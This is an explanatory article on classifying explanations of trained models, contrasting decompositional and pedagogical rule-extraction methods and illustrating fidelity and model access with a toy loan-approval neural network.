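# Decompositional and pedagogical explanations of machine learning, and the other ways of classifying explanations

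## What is an explanation of a trained model, and what information can it draw on?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose the program's general form but leave many of its numbers, sometimes billions, unset. A training procedure then adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of known cases. Such a model can be very accurate without its developers understanding how it makes decisions, because nobody wrote down how it should make them. Explainable AI is research that tries to work out how trained models make decisions, or to avoid the problem by training models simple enough to read.

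Explanations of trained models differ in where they get their information. A decompositional explanation draws on the model's internal parts, while a pedagogical explanation draws only on the outputs that the model gives to chosen inputs. The second kind is called "pedagogical" because the explanation method learns from the model's outputs, not because it makes things easy for students. Both names come from work on neural networks in the mid-1990s, and *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) sketches this history.

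The word "explanation" is used more loosely. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US standards institute NIST, define it as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. For a loan system, the output is the decision to approve or deny, and the process includes the design, data and workflow behind it. The definition is deliberately broad, so a false explanation still counts as an explanation, and accuracy is a separate requirement. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, prefer stricter terms. The *explanandum* is the thing to explain, the *explanans* is the information that explains it, and "explanation" means only the procedure that leads from one to the other.

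### A function, and the model that computes it

Viewed from outside, a trained model is a function that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input (leaving aside models that add random choices). Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, calls this function F and the model that computes it M. Räz treats what an explanation is about and where its information comes from as separate choices. An explanation can be about F, M, or a single output, and it can draw its information from F or M.

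In a neural network, M consists of many small parts, the units, joined in layers. An early kind of unit, the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s, takes several yes/no inputs and multiplies each by a number, its weight. It adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Neural Networks and Deep Learning's *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* gives the rule as

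$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_j w_j x_j > \text{threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_j$ is an input and $w_j$ its weight. A unit with output 1 "fires". A large weight lets one input count for a lot, and a negative weight makes a yes count against firing.

Three such units are enough for a toy network that decides on loans. It has four inputs, A, B, C and D. Each stands for some fact on the application form (a steady job, say) and takes the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two hidden units, so named because they sit between the inputs and the output, read the form:

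- h1 fires if 2A + 2B + 2C exceeds 3.
- h2 fires if 3D − A exceeds 1.

The output unit takes input only from the two hidden units. The loan is approved if 2h1 + 2h2 exceeds 3 and refused otherwise. The four yes/no inputs give sixteen possible applicants, few enough to check them all.

| A | B | C | D | 2A+2B+2C | h1 | 3D−A | h2 | 2h1+2h2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
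| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
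| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | approve |

The network approves four of the sixteen cases. The first four columns and the last one are F, and the columns in between are M. M can change without changing F. For example, the sum that feeds h1 is always 0, 2, 4 or 6, so moving h1's threshold from 3 to 3.5 gives a different model that computes the same function.

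### What an explainer may be allowed to see

At minimum, an explainer can see the model's output, which is "approve" for the applicant with yes for A, B and D and no for C. Submitting one input to see the output is called a query. Sixteen queries cover every possible applicant to the loan network, but real models can rarely be covered this way, because thirty yes/no inputs already make more than a billion possible applicants.

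A system could also show a score, which here is the final sum of 4, compared with a threshold of 3. Larger models often compute a probability for each possible answer, which gives more information than the answer alone. An explanation can also draw on the activations inside the model, which are the values the units take for one particular input. For this applicant, h1 and h2 are both 1. Activations change from applicant to applicant, while the weights and thresholds stay fixed after training. Anyone who has all the weights and thresholds, and knows how the units connect, can rebuild the model and run it as often as they like.

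A gradient measures how fast an output changes when something that feeds into it changes by a tiny amount. The loan network has no useful gradients, because the output of a unit with a hard threshold stays constant until its sum reaches the threshold, then flips. These sudden jumps also make such networks hard to train, as Neural Networks and Deep Learning explains, and the usual solution is to use a smooth unit. Suppose h1 outputs $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $z = 2A + 2B + 2C - 3$. Its activation for this applicant is then 0.73, and its gradient with respect to A is 0.39. For an applicant with A, B and C all yes, the gradient falls to 0.09, because the activation is already near its maximum of 1.

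Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while many explanation methods use gradients with respect to the inputs to find which inputs the output is sensitive to. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, classify these methods as needing access to a model's internals. That access is not strictly necessary, because an explainer who sees precise scores can change an input slightly, query the model again and estimate the gradient from the difference.

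Training data are not part of the finished model, so a method can use them without looking inside it. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, turns a network into a decision tree (a branching series of questions that leads to a prediction). It gets information from the network only through queries, but it uses the training data to decide how often each value should appear in those queries. Whether a method uses training data therefore doesn't determine whether its explanation is decompositional or pedagogical.

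Security researchers and auditors have their own names for these levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and see its outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, including access to sampling probabilities. The paper classes training data separately, as "outside-the-box" information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

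The meanings of these labels vary somewhat. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that runs somebody else's model and has its logs and prompts but not its weights. In the paper, the investigator with white-box access is typically the model's owner, and an outside regulator investigating after something has gone wrong typically has only black-box access.

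### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, gives linear regression and decision trees as examples of models that are interpretable by design, though it would call only the simplest of them entirely interpretable. A person may be able to check any one rule in a long list without understanding the whole list. The loan network, with seven weights and three thresholds, is small enough for a patient reader to understand directly, but it stands in for networks that are too large for that.

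A post hoc explanation is made after a model has been trained. Post hoc methods that only need to query the model are model-agnostic, so they work on a neural network, a decision tree or anything else that returns an output. Model-specific methods depend on the parts of one kind of model. *Methods Overview* warns against taking these categories too seriously. Its best example is linear regression, where multiplying each input by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives that input's Shapley value. Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs, and textbooks usually list them as model-agnostic.

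Explanations can also be local, covering one decision and the inputs near it, or global, covering the whole model. For the applicant with A, B and D, changing A, B or D alone turns the approval into a refusal, but changing C alone does not. For the applicant with yes on all four, only changing D alone leads to a refusal. Both are correct local explanations, but anyone who took the second for a global explanation would conclude that A and B never matter. The draft technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) also divides post hoc methods into local and global methods.

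A common form of post hoc explanation is the surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original and read in its place. Surrogates can be local or global. For example, a small decision tree might be fitted to imitate a network with a million weights. People can read the tree, but how much they learn about the network depends on how well the tree imitates it.

### Fidelity

The usual measure of that is fidelity. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it as the share of inputs on which the surrogate g and the model f give the same answer:

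$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

Here n is the number of inputs tested, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The surrogate "refuse everyone" agrees with the loan network on twelve of the sixteen applicants, so its fidelity is 75 percent even though it is useless. The surrogate "approve whenever D is yes" has the same fidelity, but it contains some information.

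The score also depends on which inputs are tested. Both surrogates score 100 percent on the eight applicants without D and 50 percent on the eight with D. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore includes the distribution of test inputs in its definition of fidelity, and for models that output probabilities it replaces the count of matches with an average squared difference. Other measures compare reasons or internal mechanisms instead of outputs, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a good result on one kind of measure does not guarantee a good result on another.

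Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is agreement with the facts. Craven and Shavlik measured both on a task of recognising promoters, the regions of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Their tree classified 87.6 percent of the test examples correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7 percent. So the tree must have been right in some cases where the network was wrong, which lowered its fidelity. Conversely, *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that simple linear surrogates sometimes followed a network's outputs closely yet predicted the real data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. A bank that wants to know why its network refuses people needs fidelity, but to know who will repay, it has to check predictions against whether past loans were repaid.

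Measuring fidelity takes only the model's outputs, so an outsider with query access can grade an explanation that only an insider could have made. Making one is another matter. With the weights in hand, an explainer can start at h1, with its three weights of 2 and its threshold of 3, and write a rule for each unit in turn, which is how *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) describes the decompositional approach. Without them, the explainer submits applicants, notes the decisions and looks for rules that lead straight from the form to the verdict. (Eclectic methods do some of each.)

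Information about the network's units, such as h1, could explain a loan refusal in ways that queries cannot, even if the applicant never asks about the units. Räz calls it a misconception to choose an approach by what the audience cares about, which here is the loan and not h1. The choice between examining the network's units and only querying it depends on what each approach can find out.

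## Where did the distinction come from, and do authors draw it the same way?

The words "decompositional" and "pedagogical" began as labels for methods of rule extraction, which turns a trained network into if-then rules or a decision tree. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* dates the first such method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined but has recently picked up again.

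### Rule extraction as a learning task

Many of the early methods searched through candidate rules such as "if A and D are yes, approve", checked each one against the network and kept those that held. This is difficult because there can be so many candidates. A rule can require a yes for an input, require a no, or ignore the input, so *n* yes/no inputs allow $3^n$ rules, as Craven (1996) points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. That makes 81 candidates for the loan network and about 206 trillion for a network with thirty inputs.

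Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994) proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem. A learning program needs examples with answers attached, and here the network supplies the answers. The program makes up an applicant, gets the network's decision, and adds both to its examples. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle. The network's answer always counts as correct because the aim is fidelity to the network.

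Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, a thesis that reviews the early methods, reports that in Craven and Shavlik's experiments on recognising promoters in DNA, learning took about a tenth as many operations as exhaustive search. According to the thesis, they tested only networks without hidden units, because the exhaustive search would otherwise have taken too long.

Craven and Shavlik's method used two oracles. One supplied examples, and the other checked whether a proposed rule was valid. The second could use an algorithm that works on the network's weights, so the method could rely partly on the network's internals, even though the paper gave the pedagogical family its central idea. TREPAN, the tree-building algorithm they published later, uses only queries.

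### The five criteria of 1995

In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle reviewed the field in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) and proposed a taxonomy, which some later authors call ADT after their initials. It compares methods on five criteria, which Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, also lists:

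- Expressive power is the form of rule that a method can produce. "Approve if D is yes and at least two of A, B and C are yes" describes the loan network in one rule. A method that can only join conditions with "and" needs three rules to say the same thing.
- Quality covers the accuracy and fidelity of the rules, how easy they are to understand, and their consistency. Rules are consistent if they give the same predictions when someone trains the network again and repeats the extraction.
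- Translucency is how far the method looks inside the network.
- Computational complexity is how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.
- Portability is how well the method carries over to networks with other architectures or training procedures.

Not everyone lists the same five. Duch's lecture notes, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, list six. They leave out portability and add special training schemes and the treatment of "linguistic variables", which take values such as "high" and "low".

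The decompositional and pedagogical families are defined only by where they fall on the translucency criterion. At one end, a decompositional method treats the network as separate hidden and output units and finds rules for each. At the other, a pedagogical method treats the whole network as a black box. Eclectic methods come in between. Under the 1995 definition quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, they use knowledge of the architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm", a program that learns rules or trees from examples.

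A method's family has little to do with the rules it produces, as the loan network illustrates. A decompositional explainer works out from the weights that h1 fires when at least two of A, B and C are yes, that h2 fires when D is yes, and that approval requires both to fire. A pedagogical explainer runs all sixteen possible applicants through the network and looks for a pattern in the decisions. Both can arrive at the same rule, with the same expressive power and 100 percent fidelity.

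Translucency is nevertheless the criterion that lasted. Corbett-Clark noted in 1998 that authors rarely used the other criteria to classify methods. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* lists later surveys, most of which classify methods as pedagogical, decompositional or eclectic.

### Who coined the names?

Later authors credit the distinction differently. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* credits Craven and Shavlik with introducing the pedagogical approach and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle with naming it. Al Iqbal credits Craven and Shavlik with the category "decompositional". Both could be true, since one is about the term "pedagogical" and the other about "decompositional". Corbett-Clark describes the 1995 taxonomy as an extension of the 1994 paper, which fits either account.

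Craven's 1996 thesis is better evidence. It appeared a year after the taxonomy and reviewed much the same methods under the headings "global" and "local". If Craven had coined "pedagogical" and "decompositional", he would probably have kept using them. However, he does describe local methods as "decomposing" a network into single-layer networks, so "decompositional" could still have started with him and Shavlik. Most likely, the idea of learning rules from queries came from Craven and Shavlik in 1994, while the three-way scheme and the name "pedagogical" came from the 1995 survey. Who first wrote "decompositional" remains unsettled.

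Craven's headings can mislead a modern reader because he used "local" for a rule about one unit rather than one decision. The rule for h1 is local in his sense, even though it holds for all sixteen applicants.

### The revision of 1998

The 1995 taxonomy dealt mainly with feedforward networks, in which signals travel in one direction from input to output. The conference paper *The truth is in there* (1997) argued that the field needed a rigorous taxonomy for work on rule extraction to proceed systematically. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) adapted the scheme to more types of network, including recurrent ones, and to forms of explanation other than rules. They also called for a consistent theoretical basis for a field that had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

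Recurrent networks don't fit neatly into the original categories. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some of its activations over to the next step, as a kind of memory. Researchers often describe it with a finite-state automaton, which is a list of states and, for each state and each possible input, the state that comes next. Craven describes one way to find the states, which is to divide the activation range of each hidden unit into *q* intervals. With *s* units, this gives $q^s$ combinations of intervals, each of which can serve as a state. For example, three units with two intervals each give eight states. The method uses activations inside the network, but each state depends on all the hidden units together, so the result contains no rules for individual units.

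*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports a scheme with four families. It adds "compositional" methods, which build rules from groups of hidden units, and finds that researchers use them much more often than the others to extract automata. A compositional method may have access to just as much of the network as a decompositional one, and differs only in how finely it divides the network. A method's place on the translucency scale therefore depends on this division as well as on access.

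### Do later authors use the same definitions?

Authors agree that a method is decompositional if it writes a rule for each unit from that unit's weights, and pedagogical if it only queries the model. Harder cases show that they use two different tests.

One way to draw the distinction is by whether the method uses the model's internals. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) calls an algorithm pedagogical if the network's weights or activations cannot be observed directly. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), an article on data-protection law, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale similarly contrast opening the black box with querying it "like an oracle".

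The other test is what the rules describe. Corbett-Clark calls a method decompositional if its rules copy the network's structure, usually with one rule per unit. Pedagogical methods generate rules by observing the network's outputs, but they may also use the weights, as long as their rules don't follow the network's structure. Craven makes the same distinction between local and global methods, as does Duch, who describes translucency as the analysis of individual nodes versus the total network function.

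The tests each give a different answer for validity interval analysis (VIA), which Thrun presented in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* as a way to extract if-then rules. To check a proposed rule, VIA works out what range of values each unit could take if the rule applied, and passes these ranges forward and backward through the network's layers. This requires the network's weights, but the finished rules mention only the inputs and the output. Al Iqbal classifies VIA as pedagogical. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) does too, even though it describes pedagogical methods as working without going through every layer and unit, and VIA does go through them. Corbett-Clark puts VIA in a separate family, "functional", for methods that send ranges of values through a network.

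Authors also disagree about how to classify DEDEC, a method by Tickle and colleagues. It uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance and then learns rules from examples. Corbett-Clark calls it pedagogical, while Al Iqbal calls it eclectic.

"Eclectic" has more than one meaning. For Al Iqbal, an eclectic method analyses the network unit by unit but learns its rules from examples instead of deriving them from the weights. His eclectic algorithm, HERETIC, runs the training data through the network, records each unit's inputs and outputs, fits a decision tree to each unit, and then combines the trees. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* defines eclectic methods almost the other way round, as those that examine the units but extract rules directly from inputs to outputs. By that definition HERETIC is decompositional, because it makes rules for every unit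 and then combines them.

*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* gives the loosest definition. It says a decompositional method uses "the architecture of the network and/or its outputs". Taken literally, that includes methods that use only the outputs, which are usually called pedagogical. The wording may just be careless, since one of the paper's examples is an algorithm that extracts rules for each layer and then merges them.

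The 2023 review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* has the tidiest scheme, because it effectively applies both tests. A method that uses no internal information is pedagogical. A method that does use it is decompositional if it produces rules for each unit, and eclectic if its rules go straight from input to output. The last column of this table applies those definitions to the four methods.

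| Method | What it reads | What its rules describe | How authors have filed it | By the 2023 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | outputs | the whole network | pedagogical (Al Iqbal) | pedagogical |
| VIA | weights | the whole network | pedagogical (Al Iqbal), functional (Corbett-Clark) | eclectic |
| DEDEC | weights and outputs | the whole network | pedagogical (Corbett-Clark), eclectic (Al Iqbal) | eclectic |
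| HERETIC | activations | each unit | eclectic (Al Iqbal) | decompositional |

The test based on the rules has a serious drawback outside rule extraction, because many modern explanations are not rules. It makes no sense to ask whether a gradient, for example, copies the network's structure, but we can still ask what information went into it. Sorting explanations by their source of information therefore works for every kind of explanation. By that test alone, VIA counts as decompositional.

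### When "pedagogical" came to mean teaching

In the 1995 scheme, the learner is the extraction method. But "pedagogical" ordinarily describes something that helps people learn, and Craven's thesis also uses it that way, in a footnote that simplifies a formula "for pedagogical purposes".

Reuben Binns and colleagues moved the technical term towards this everyday meaning in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), a study of how people judge automated decisions. They define a pedagogical explanation as one that teaches something about how a model works instead of representing the model directly. Their definition no longer specifies where the information comes from.

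Suppose a bank's engineer reads the weights of the loan network and correctly tells an applicant, "Without a yes for D, nothing else on the form could have got you the loan." This explanation is pedagogical under Binns and colleagues' definition, because it teaches the applicant something without representing the network. It is decompositional under the older definition, because the engineer got it from the weights. A large decision tree built from queries and offered as a stand-in for the whole network is pedagogical in the older sense, but it fits Binns and colleagues' definition of pedagogical badly, since its purpose is to represent the model.

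The change affects what a regulator can conclude when a company calls an explanation "pedagogical". In the older sense of the word, anyone who can query the model could produce a similar explanation. The regulator can't assume this if the company uses the newer sense, because the company may have needed the model's weights.

It can also raise false hopes of clarity. Several authors classify VIA as pedagogical, but it can produce too many rules to teach from. Corbett-Clark reports that Thrun applied it to a network that predicts whether the tip of a robot arm is above a table. Ten rules covered 30.2 percent of the space within the arm's reach, and it took 10,000 rules to cover 84.4 percent.

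### Are the newer terms synonyms?

Two more recent pairs of terms look like translations of "decompositional" and "pedagogical". The first is "model-specific" and "model-agnostic". *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* calls the pedagogical approach "inherently model-agnostic", which is true of TREPAN. The 2023 review is less consistent, first comparing the pair with translucency and later treating portability as a special case of it.

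A pedagogical method can in fact be model-specific. Suppose an explainer knows that a credit model computes its score by simple addition:

$$\text{score} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$$

If an application has no for every input, the model returns *b*. If it has yes only for the first input, the model returns $b + w_1$, and subtracting *b* gives $w_1$. Five queries are enough to recover the entire model. The method is pedagogical because it uses only the model's outputs, but it works only on models that add terms in this way.

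The loan network is not such a model. If it showed its final sum as a score, the same five queries would return 2 for the form with only D, and 0 for the empty form and the forms with only A, only B or only C. The resulting explanation would be that only D counts and that no applicant can reach the threshold of 3, although four of the sixteen applicants do.

The other pair of terms, black-box and white-box, usually describes what access a person has, while "pedagogical" and "decompositional" describe what a particular explanation draws on. In one case in Craven's thesis, the access was white-box but the explanations were pedagogical. Andreas Weigend gave Craven a network for predicting exchange rates, along with its data. Craven could have examined every weight, but he ran TREPAN instead, which produced trees without using the weights. Someone who can only submit queries can't make a decompositional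 explanation, because they can't read the weights.

### Two kinds, or a matter of degree?

The one sharp distinction is whether an explanation uses something from inside the model, which determines whether someone with only query access could have made it. Within each group, methods differ in how much access they need. Among those that look inside the model, HERETIC needs the activations of every unit but not the weights, while VIA needs the weights. Among pedagogical methods, the five-query trick needs exact scores, while TREPAN needs only the network's final answer.

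"Eclectic" is therefore a poor name for a midpoint between decompositional and pedagogical methods. DEDEC uses a network's weights, as many decompositional methods do, but Al Iqbal classes it as eclectic because it then learns rules from examples. Translucency combines how much of the network a method has access to, how finely it divides the network, and whether it learns from examples or analyses the weights. A list of the outputs, activations and weights used to produce an explanation is more useful to someone who wants to reproduce it than the name of its category.

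## How do decompositional methods take a model apart?

The oldest decompositional methods work from a network's weights. For each unit, they search for sets of inputs that make it fire regardless of the other inputs, and turn each set into a rule. They then chain the rules together until only the original inputs and the final decision remain.

### Subset search

In the loan network, h1 fires if 2A + 2B + 2C exceeds 3. A subset search first tries each input alone. A single yes brings the sum to 2, which isn't enough. Any two bring it to 4, so the search finds three sets that make h1 fire: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. The full set {A, B, C} also works, but the search drops it because the smaller sets already cover it.

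Negative weights require a second step, because a yes for an input with a negative weight makes the unit less likely to fire. The program in Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) first finds sets of positive links whose weights add up to more than the threshold. For each set, it then checks which negative links could bring the sum back below the threshold. For h2, D contributes 3, which exceeds the threshold of 1 by 2, and A can lower the sum by only 1. The rule for h2 is therefore "D". If A's weight had been −3, the rule would have been "D and not A".

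The output unit fires only when h1 and h2 both do. Substituting their rules gives three ways to get a loan: A, B and D; A, C and D; or B, C and D. The combined rule is "D and at least two of A, B and C".

This process drops the weight of −1 from A to h2. An engineer who reads the weights can see that A counts slightly against an applicant at h2, but this never changes a decision. Nobody could discover it from queries, because the network would return the same final sum for every applicant without the link. But if the bank later raised h2's threshold from 1 to 2, h2 would never fire for an applicant with A, and A would become a reason for refusal.

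Real units have many more links, so the search takes much more computation. A unit with *n* yes/no inputs has $2^n$ possible sets, so each extra link doubles the number. Towell and Shavlik's network for recognising promoters in DNA had 228 inputs, and a unit connected to all of them would have about $4 \times 10^{68}$ sets. Some earlier programs limited the number of conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead, and their search still returned 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter network.

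### M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that groups of those rules often fitted the pattern "at least M of these N conditions". The three rules for h1, for example, become "2 of {A, B, C}". The reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions, and "at least 5 of these 10" replaces 252 separate rules.

Their method, MofN, looks for this pattern directly:

1. It groups each unit's links by weight and gives every link in a group the group's average weight.
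2. It removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit fires, along with groups that never matter for the training examples.
3. It retrains the thresholds, because the first two steps can introduce errors.
4. It writes the remaining links and threshold as a rule and simplifies it where possible.

In one of their examples, a unit has four links with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong links add up to 12.2. The threshold lies between these values, so the weak links never affect whether the unit reaches it, and the rule is "2 of the 3 strong inputs". The time this takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of links, which is far slower than doubling with every link.

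On the training examples, MofN's rules agreed with the promoter network 99 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for subset search. On a second task, finding the points where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a gene's sequence, the figures were 93 and 86 percent. However, the rules rarely reproduced the networks' mistakes. When the second network was wrong, MofN's rules agreed with it only 31 percent of the time, so they explain its mistakes less well than their overall agreement of 93 percent suggests.

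These networks were also unusually easy to interpret. Towell and Shavlik built them from existing biological rules, so the hidden units started out with known meanings, and the method assumes that training left those meanings mostly intact. Networks usually start from random weights, so their hidden units have no known meanings to begin with.

### Units that are neither on nor off

Subset search adds up whole weights because it assumes that every unit's output is close to either 0 or 1. Each link then carries its full weight or nothing. This is exactly true of the loan network, but suppose h1 and h2 were smooth units instead, with the output $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where *z* is the unit's sum minus its threshold. The bank still approves a loan if 2h1 + 2h2 exceeds 3. For the four applicants whom the original network approves, the results are:

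| Yes for | h1 | h2 | 2h1+2h2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.92 | refuse |
| A, C, D | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.92 | refuse |
| B, C, D | 0.73 | 0.88 | 3.22 | approve |
| A, B, C, D | 0.95 | 0.73 | 3.37 | approve |

The weights and thresholds haven't changed, so a subset search still returns "D and at least two of A, B and C". That rule is now wrong for two applicants, because the smooth network approves only people with B, C and D. The weight of −1 from A to h2, which made no difference before, now makes the network reject both of them.

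One remedy is to make the units steeper by multiplying *z* by a constant. Towell and Shavlik use 5 or more when they retrain the thresholds, while Al Iqbal recommends more than 100 and trains the network with that constant from the start. With a factor of 5, the smooth loan network goes back to approving all four applicants. But two decisions have changed, so the extracted rule explains a different network from the one the bank was using.

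Some units also represent quantities that can't be reduced to yes or no. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes a network that learned to make the first call in bridge. Its developers distinguished "hard" hidden units, whose outputs they could treat as 0 or 1, from "soft" ones. The input to one hidden unit rose linearly with the number of points in the hand. Treating such a unit as on or off would preserve only whether the hand had more than a certain number of points.

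The problem is worse in deep networks, which have several hidden layers. Many of them use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output 0 if their sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. A unit counted as "on" could then be outputting 0.2 or 200. Errors can also build up, because each layer's rounded values feed into the next.

The assumption can fail even in a very small network. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, trained one on XOR, which is yes when exactly one of its two inputs is yes. The network's units output values between −1 and 1, and one unit in the last hidden layer is enough to determine the answer. That unit outputs −0.44 or −0.37 when the answer is no, and −0.23 or 0.52 when it is yes. Treating negative values as "off" and positive ones as "on" gets one of the four cases wrong, but a cut-off of −0.3 gets them all right.

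### Fitting rules between layers

Newer methods find such cut-offs from data. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) introduced one for networks with any number of hidden layers. DeepRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activations of the hidden units. It then uses C4.5, an ordinary decision-tree program, to build a tree that predicts the network's decision from the activations in the last hidden layer. For each test in that tree, such as "is unit 2 above 0.5?", C4.5 builds another tree that predicts the answer from the activations one layer back. This continues until the trees refer only to the network's inputs. DeepRED then substitutes the rules from these trees into one another and deletes impossible rules and redundant conditions.

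In the smooth loan network, one tree that fits all sixteen applicants approves a loan in two cases: if h1 is above 0.5 and h2 is above 0.8, or if h1 is above 0.9 and h2 is above 0.5. The next trees have to explain those four tests:

- h1 is above 0.5 if at least two of A, B and C are yes.
- h1 is above 0.9 if A, B and C are all yes.
- h2 is above 0.5 if D is yes.
- h2 is above 0.8 if D is yes and A is no.

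Substitution gives "B, C and D but not A" for the first case and "A, B, C and D" for the second. Together they simplify to "B, C and D", which is correct for every applicant. Using two cut-offs per unit fixes the error caused by treating the units as on or off.

One step in this procedure looks pedagogical. C4.5 learns from a layer's inputs and outputs without using the weights, much as a query-only method learns from the inputs and outputs of the whole network. DeepRED is still decompositional, because it needs the hidden activations.

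The subset-search rule for h1 follows from the weights, so it holds for every possible input, but a tree fitted to examples might fail on other inputs. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a set of extracted rules always holds is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for networks of simple on/off units. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check once someone has found it, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every network.

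### What the layer-by-layer methods achieve

Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with a baseline in which C4.5 learned only from the network's inputs and outputs. The biggest difference was on an eight-input version of XOR, which is yes when an odd number of inputs are yes. With 150 of the 256 possible inputs as training examples, DeepRED found rules that matched the network perfectly, while the baseline did no better than chance.

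Decision trees struggle with this task because they test one input at a time, and no single input gives any information about the answer. The network combines the inputs in stages, starting with pairs, so each of DeepRED's trees has a much smaller problem to solve. In a four-input version, as few as four of the sixteen possible examples can be enough, if they include every combination of the first two inputs and every combination of the last two. However, Zilke and colleagues built the XOR network by hand, and training would probably have produced a less orderly one. The perfect rules also had 1,024 conditions in total, so they were not easy to read.

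The other results were mixed. DeepRED did better than the baseline on an artificial task that required comparing continuous inputs with each other, which decision trees handle badly. It did clearly worse on a similar task that suited trees. About 46 percent of the 141 runs stopped early, mostly because they ran out of memory. For a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and only after less important inputs were removed.

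Substitution uses up the memory. If a rule has three conditions and the layer below has four ways to meet each one, substitution turns that rule into $4^3 = 64$ rules, and the same growth can happen again at the next layer.

In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues presented a more efficient version called REM-D. It uses C5.0, a faster successor to C4.5, and substitutes rules as soon as it extracts them. They applied it to networks that classify breast cancers from the activity of about 1,000 genes. For networks predicting a tumour's oestrogen-receptor status, which helps doctors choose a treatment, the rules agreed with the network on 92.6 percent of patients. Extraction produced a median of 103 rules and took a median of 101 seconds.

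A second network distinguished two types of tumour that look different under a microscope. Fidelity was 88.4 percent, with a median of 137 rules and 144 seconds. But 91 percent of the patients had the same type of tumour, so a single rule that always predicted this type would probably also have agreed with the network on most patients.

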